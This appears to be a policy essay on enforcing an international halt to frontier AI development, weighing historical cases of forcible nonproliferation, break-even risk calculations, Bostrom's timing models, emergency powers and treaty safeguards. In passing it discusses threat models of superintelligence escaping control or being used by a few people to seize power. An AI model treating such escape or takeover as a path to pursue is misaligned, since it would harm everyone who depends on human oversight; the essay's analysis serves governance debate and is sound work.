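In 2010, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a statistical study of cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They compared these cases with pairs of countries in which no attack was considered. A government was more likely to attack, or consider it, if it had fought the target country before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policies were far apart.

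This helps explain who gets attacked but not whether attacks work. In a second study, in 2011, Kreps and Fuhrmann asked whether past attacks had delayed the target's progress towards a bomb. Some had, but many of them were part of larger wars, which makes it hard to separate the effect of bombing a reactor from the effects of the fighting. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of cases in which governments bombed or considered bombing nuclear facilities, describes such attacks as relatively rare.

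The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that air strikes do not always produce the desired results. They may halt a nuclear program for a while, but they can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. These risks are greater when the target already has advanced nuclear skills, since its scientists can start again.

The 2010 study is more troubling for a halt to AI. If a treaty lets any member attack a forbidden project, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, members will probably be quicker to bomb an enemy's data center than a friend's, even if both are equally dangerous.

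### The cases compared

The table combines these cases with the bans that governments and scientists upheld, or failed to uphold, without armed force.

| Case | Coercion used | Success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Colleagues' disapproval | No known breach | Months of delay for researchers |
| Oil discharged by tankers | Detention in port | Almost complete once ships needed visible equipment | Higher costs for shipowners |
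| Krasnoyarsk radar | Delay of later arms agreements | Soviet Union agreed to remove it | Years of dispute |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Prospect of rivals' tests | Collapsed | Record number of tests in 1962 |
| Nuclear tests since 1996 | Prospect of rivals' tests, some sanctions | Very few tests | Disputes over tests too small to detect |
| CFCs | Trade restrictions, alongside aid | About 99 per cent phased out | Illegal production in China |
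| Commercial whaling | Threats to fishing rights | Far fewer whales killed | Whaling in the name of research |
| Biological weapons | None to speak of | Huge Soviet breach | Misplaced trust in the ban |
| International Criminal Court | Arrest warrants | Poor against leaders in office | Limits on suspects' travel |
| Atlantic slave trade | Seizures, raids, attacks on Brazil and Lagos | Ended after sixty years | British deaths, war scares, colonial rule in Lagos |
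| NPT as a whole | Sanctions and pressure on allies | Nine nuclear-armed states | Resentment of the five privileged members |
| Osirak, 1981 | Air strike | Disputed, at best a delay | Secret weapons program |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | War, sanctions, bombing, invasion | Disarmed before the invasion | Poverty and a disastrous war |
| North Korea | Sanctions, possible attack in 1994 | Failed after an eight-year freeze | Hardship and isolation |
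| Iran | Sabotage, sanctions, air strikes, blockade | Plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for | Regional war, loss of inspections |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Air strike | No known rebuilding | None of much size |
| Syria's chemical weapons | Threat of attack, later missile strikes | Most of the stockpile removed | Further attacks with hidden weapons |

These cases show that force can uphold a ban and that it can fail badly, but they cannot establish how often it works. Six involved an attack or an explicit threat of one: the slave trade, Osirak, Iraq after 1991, Iran and the two Syrian cases. If three count as successes (the slave trade, Iraq's disarmament and the Syrian reactor), the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 12 to 88 per cent, even if the six were a random sample.

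These cases are not a random sample, because people remember the dramatic ones, and a government that gave up a weapons plan for fear of attack may have left no trace of it. Whether a case looks like a success also depends on when it is judged. In 1849, after four decades of patrols, most observers could reasonably have called the campaign against the slave trade a failure. The strike on Osirak looked much more successful in 1982 than it did in 1991.

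Governments have mostly used force against countries that could not do much in return. Britain seized Portuguese ships and burned Brazilian ones, but it backed down in 1841 and 1858 when the United States objected to its searches. The United States bombed Iraq and Iran but not North Korea. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither government attacked. The United States and China are the countries most able to build frontier AI, and nobody could bomb either with so little risk.

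### How AI differs

AI is easier to stop than a nuclear program in one respect. Iraq and Iran learned to make their own centrifuges, so they could replace what they lost. Few countries can make advanced AI chips, so a government that lost a data center to an air strike might wait a long time for another if the chip makers refused to supply it. An embargo after the attack could remove much of the need for repeated bombing.

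Software makes the problem harder. Iran's enriched uranium weighs hundreds of kilograms, and Iran would have to process it further to make a bomb. A finished AI model can be copied to another country in minutes, so an attack on the building where a company trained it may achieve nothing. Enforcers would have to strike before training was finished, when they would know least about how dangerous the model would be. They would be in roughly the position of the American government in 2003, which feared what Iraq might have and would not wait for the inspectors. Even a large shutdown of data centers would leave the researchers' knowledge intact, as the attack on Osirak left Iraq's scientists able to try another method.

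The third difference is that AI companies sell their models to businesses and the public, whereas a nuclear weapon earns its owner nothing. The slave trade is a better comparison here, since British West Indian sugar was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income when Parliament voted for abolition. Slave traders had a strong reason to keep finding new flags to sail under, and AI companies would have a similar reason to look for a country outside the treaty. A country that stopped training frontier models but kept buying services from new ones trained abroad would add to that incentive. It would be repeating Britain's mistake of 1846, when it opened its market to slave-grown sugar while its navy was still chasing slave ships.

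## Whether the enforcer's power would become the greater danger

Britain sent its navy to stop the slave trade and ended up ruling Lagos. Critics of a halt fear something similar on a larger scale. A coalition that could count every AI chip, question researchers and bomb data centers might use those powers for other purposes, or refuse to give them up. This could happen even if the halt worked. Whether this risk would make the halt a mistake depends on how likely it is and what would happen without a halt.

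### Freedom with a halt and without one

Critics usually compare a halt with the freedoms people have now. The police state Matthew Barnett describes and the cartel Dean Ball describes both look terrible compared with a world in which anyone with enough money may train a model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that a moratorium by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

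Scher and colleagues accept that officials could misuse parts of their draft treaty, including the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. But they think a race to build superintelligence poses a far greater authoritarian danger. They expect a private company to win that race, perhaps with government help. If the company could control its system, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in the world, with hardly any public oversight.

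Their comparison is the better kind because today's freedoms may not survive the race. Still, "one to ten" is a guess, and small groups of people already run most large companies without ruling over anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone predicting that outcome has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail.

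Rulers today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can disobey or go on strike. A ruler whose superintelligent AI systems did all this work would have much less reason to fear these people. The treaty's enforcers would still need thousands of inspectors, and the governments behind them would still need soldiers and taxpayers. People could therefore resist the enforcers and their governments more easily than they could resist such a ruler, at least while the halt prevented anyone from building AI that could replace the people they depend on.

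But the argument assumes that somebody could control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues doubt. If a developer has only a one-in-ten chance of keeping control, the chance that its leaders use the system to become tyrants is at most one in ten. Someone who is almost sure that superintelligence would kill everyone must think it unlikely to produce a human tyrant, and so should defend the halt mainly as a way to prevent extinction.

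The treaty would also leave some tools of oppression in place, because governments could keep their existing AI systems, which can already search recordings and messages for signs of dissent. On the other hand, a country that won the race would have a strong motive to stop others from building a rival system, by force if necessary, so the world might get a coercive enforcer without having agreed to a halt.

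### A break-even example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that without a halt there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a separate 5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny, and that a halt cuts the chance of catastrophe to 4 per cent. Let *w* be how bad lasting tyranny is compared with catastrophe, so that *w* is 1 if they are equally bad and 0.5 if tyranny is half as bad. The halt does less expected harm if its own risk of tyranny, *T* per cent, satisfies

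**4 + wT < 10 + 5w, or T < 5 + 6/w**

If lasting tyranny and extinction are equally bad, the halt is worthwhile as long as its tyranny risk stays under 11 per cent. The limit rises to 17 per cent if tyranny is half as bad as extinction, and falls to 8 per cent if it is twice as bad. In all three cases a halt can be worthwhile even if it makes tyranny more likely, because it prevents enough catastrophes to compensate. The limits change a great deal with the other inputs.

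| What changes | Catastrophe without a halt | Catastrophe with a halt | Tyranny without a halt | Limit on T if equally bad | Limit on T if tyranny is half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 17% |
| The race is likely to leave a few people in control | 10% | 4% | 20% | 26% | 32% |
| AI is as safe as Ball thinks | 0.01% | 0.004% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Several countries carry on in secret | 10% | 9% | 5% | 6% | 7% |
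| AI advances dangerously fast after the halt | 10% | 12% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

Ball disputes the first column of numbers. He estimates that there is almost no risk of catastrophe for a halt to prevent, so even a slight increase in the risk of tyranny would be too much. Scher and colleagues would give higher figures for both dangers in the no-halt case. Barnett mainly disputes *T*, which he would probably put well above 11 per cent for a halt of many decades.

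The length of the halt matters because the risk of tyranny accumulates. If each year of enforcement carried a 0.5 per cent risk, the cumulative risk would pass 11 per cent after about 23 years. At 2 per cent a year, it would pass 11 per cent in less than six years. A longer halt might also prevent more catastrophes, but only if researchers were still learning how to make AI safe. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and evidence from past institutions is relevant mainly to *T*.

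### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The example also leaves out what people would lose by waiting. Bostrom (2026) emphasises this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, although he earlier argued that a vulnerable world might need extraordinary powers. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence under human control might cure most of what kills them. His paper considers only the interests of people already alive.

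In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live. Advanced medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,**

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. One critic said that this would appeal only to people willing to let 97 per cent of humanity die so that the rest could live longer. Bostrom answered that the model doesn't show that such a risk is acceptable, and that his later models take account of things it ignores.

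In one of those models, safety research reduces the danger by a fixed fraction every year while people go on dying of other causes. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under his formula is about nine years. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best delay is about eight months, and below about 19 per cent it is zero. When he assumes that researchers learn fastest once they can study a finished system, the best plan is often to build it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it into general use.

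We can add these deaths to the break-even example. About 620 million people, or 7.8 per cent of 8 billion, would die during a ten-year halt. Suppose superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths in the 85 per cent of cases that end in neither catastrophe nor tyranny. The delay would then do as much harm as adding 6.6 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. That lowers the limit on *T* from 11 to 4.4 per cent, so the halt would have to make tyranny less likely than it is without one. But the limit rises again because no system could abolish death on its first day, and because anyone who cares about future generations will count extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

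Coercion gets much less attention in the paper. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause could backfire, and one is that the "strong control apparatus" needed to enforce it shifts the future in a more totalitarian direction. He does not estimate how likely this is, but his formula can give a rough idea of how much it would matter. If every year of waiting also carried a 1 per cent chance of a tyranny as bad as death, the nine-year wait would shrink to just under seven. So if the initial danger from AI was high, even a serious risk of tyranny would shorten a halt without removing the case for one.

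The risk also depends on who does the pausing. A leading company that uses its head start to make its system safer needs no enforcer, and its pause ends when rivals catch up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive but notes that the leaders are only a few months ahead. A single government's moratorium might exempt military work, which would make AI more secretive and could help officials seize power. An international prohibition with effective inspections could close that loophole, but it might become permanent, and he sees some risk that its enforcers would eventually create a kind of global totalitarianism. He thinks the United States and China might manage to suspend large training runs for a fixed period if they were level in the race.

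He also explains how a halt could last for ever without anybody planning it. Officials could keep postponing the launch of superintelligence, as a swimmer at the edge of cold water keeps deciding to go in a minute later, especially if they were neither old nor ill and so had little to lose by waiting. Competition would normally end the delay, but an international body with broad discretion over timing would have no competitor. Repeated postponement seems a more likely route to a permanent enforcer than a conspiracy, because everyone involved could mean well.

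Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent. A reader commenting on the paper predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration, although it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he does not claim only the interests of existing people matter, but that they deserve a place in a fuller view. This is a fair defence, and he explicitly says that the models do not imply any particular policy. Another reader answered his point about totalitarianism with the familiar comparison to nuclear and chemical weapons controls, which does not cover the monitoring of researchers.

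### Whether emergency powers last

Governments have often claimed special powers to deal with a great danger. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. *When Democracy has a Fever*, an earlier version of the study, reported 59 per cent, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the analysis. These are relative increases, so if 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise have eroded in a given year, 75 per cent more means 7 in 100.

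The earlier version's subtitle describes emergencies as both a symptom and an accelerator of the decline. Leaders who already want to weaken parliament have a good reason to declare an emergency, so emergency powers probably do not cause the whole difference. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* describes a comparison of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey that also links emergencies to faster erosion, but five countries cannot show how often such powers end harmlessly.

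In individual cases, emergency powers have sometimes lasted for decades and sometimes ended much sooner. Egypt's government kept a state of emergency in force from 1981 until 2012. In India, Indira Gandhi jailed her opponents and censored the press under an emergency in 1975, but she called an election after nearly 19 months and lost. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours, and a court later removed him from office. The British identity cards of 1939 are a closer parallel to a register of chips and researchers. The government issued them because of the war, and the police were still asking drivers for them five years after it ended. Parliament and the courts remained strong throughout, and the government scrapped the cards in 1952.

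Special powers do not reliably make people safer either. When natural disasters affected similar numbers of people, more died in countries where declaring an emergency gave the executive greater advantages.

A treaty to halt AI would differ from a state of emergency, which often lets one leader bypass parliament on many subjects. The coalition would deal only with AI, and the United States and China would have to agree on its main decisions. But each member government would gain powers at home, such as tracking researchers and punishing them for forbidden work. The record of emergency powers applies much more directly to these powers, especially in countries with weak courts.

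### Inspectorates without armies

The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates are the best evidence that an international body can inspect widely without coming to rule anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 1997, and neither has acquired armed forces. By 2023, the chemical inspectors had watched governments destroy all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

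The inspectors' powers did grow. After the nuclear agency discovered Iraq's secret program, its board approved a model protocol in 1997 that lets inspectors look for undeclared material, but each country decides whether to accept it. In 2018 the members of the chemical weapons treaty voted, over Russia's objections, to let their inspectorate name those responsible for attacks. In both cases the members made the change, which let inspectors investigate more but not punish anyone.

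Powerful states have controlled inspectors more often than the reverse. In 2002 the United States had José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, removed, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that intelligence agents had worked under cover among the UN inspectors in Iraq. An AI inspectorate is therefore more likely to come under the control of its strongest members than to become tyrannical itself.

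The draft by Scher and colleagues makes this easier. Its technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Those two governments would also pay for it and could dismiss its head, who otherwise serves a four-year term that the council can renew once. They would receive a regularly updated account of every other member's AI industry, and the treaty would let them attack a forbidden project. The record of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates suggests that inspection is fairly harmless when someone other than the inspectors decides whether to use force. That record is weaker evidence about a system in which the same two governments inspect, judge and may strike.

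### Safeguards and their price

To prevent abuse, Scher and colleagues suggest shared control between countries, narrow authority and transparency, though they do not detail how these would work in domestic law. Most of the available safeguards make a halt somewhat harder to enforce.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | How it weakens enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow definition of forbidden work | Policing of ordinary computing | Developers look for methods outside the definition |
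| American and Chinese vetoes | Either country using the council alone | The council cannot act against either of them |
| Independent approval before an attack | Attacks on a pretext | A training run may finish first |
| Limits on sharing inspectors' findings | Spying and the selection of targets | Rivals have less reason to trust the results |
| An expiry date | Powers that continue from habit | Violators can wait for the end |
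| Easy withdrawal | Countries trapped under rules they reject | A country can leave in order to build AI |

A narrow mandate is hard to write. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it should not cover spellcheckers. But if the treaty banned only today's methods, researchers might make rapid progress with new ones. The definition would therefore need updating, and whoever updates it would hold much of the power that a narrow mandate is supposed to deny them.

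The vetoes protect the United States and China from each other, but they do not protect countries without a veto, such as Brazil, from the two acting together. They also limit the council's new powers better than its existing ones, because either country can block a relaxation of the restrictions as well as an extension. Since the treaty has no end date, one government could keep the halt in place for decades.

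Expiry dates are meant to prevent this, and they at least force legislators to vote on keeping a power, but legislators can renew it as easily as they created it. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed only in 2020.

An end date also weakens any penalty that works by exclusion. Suppose a country would gain 50 by cheating on a treaty and lose 20 for each year it was shut out of the treaty's benefits. If the other members are sure to notice, exclusion deters the country only while the treaty has more than two and a half years left. Finke adds that the treaty might have to restrict companies' preparations for a burst of development when it ends.

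The halt could instead end when certain conditions are met. None of the eight earlier agreements that Finke reviewed has criteria for ending the whole agreement. Some run for a set number of years, but most provisions on ending in these agreements concern a single country that wants to leave. National constitutions have a similar gap. *Permanent Emergency* finds that they contain far more on how governments declare emergencies than on how emergencies must end.

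Good conditions for ending the halt are hard to find because those that are easy to check tend to be poor measures of safety. Anyone can tell whether five years have passed, for example. Progress in safety research is more relevant, but experts may disagree about whether it is enough, and companies would try to satisfy the wording of any test without solving the problem behind it. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an accident. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for an established consensus on how to make superintelligence safe and a record of success lasting years. They add that leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power, and each extra demand makes a permanent halt more likely.

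Finke's proposed treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would draw up exit conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also leave if extraordinary events required it. The notice period would be four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, so a member that saw an outsider start to build one would be free to respond in time.

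This reverses the default in the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which the halt continues until both council members agree to relax it. Finke's version protects much better against an enforcer that refuses to give up its power, but much less well against a premature launch. He assumes that China and the members of NATO would sign, 33 countries in all. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting the conditions, the chance that all would accept is only 18 per cent. He suggests that a smaller group could decide instead, which would make agreement more likely but give the other countries less say.

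The withdrawal terms involve the same choice. A country leaving the stricter treaty must give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters, while one leaving Finke's could keep its chips and start training four months later. He expects members to comply mainly to protect their reputations, so his treaty relies less on enforcement that easy withdrawal could weaken.

Governments could reduce the conflict by giving each power its own end date. The powers to interview researchers and track their jobs could lapse after five years unless members renewed them, while the chip register, which exposes far fewer people to official pressure, could last longer. The research ban would weaken first, and better algorithms would then gradually make the register less useful.
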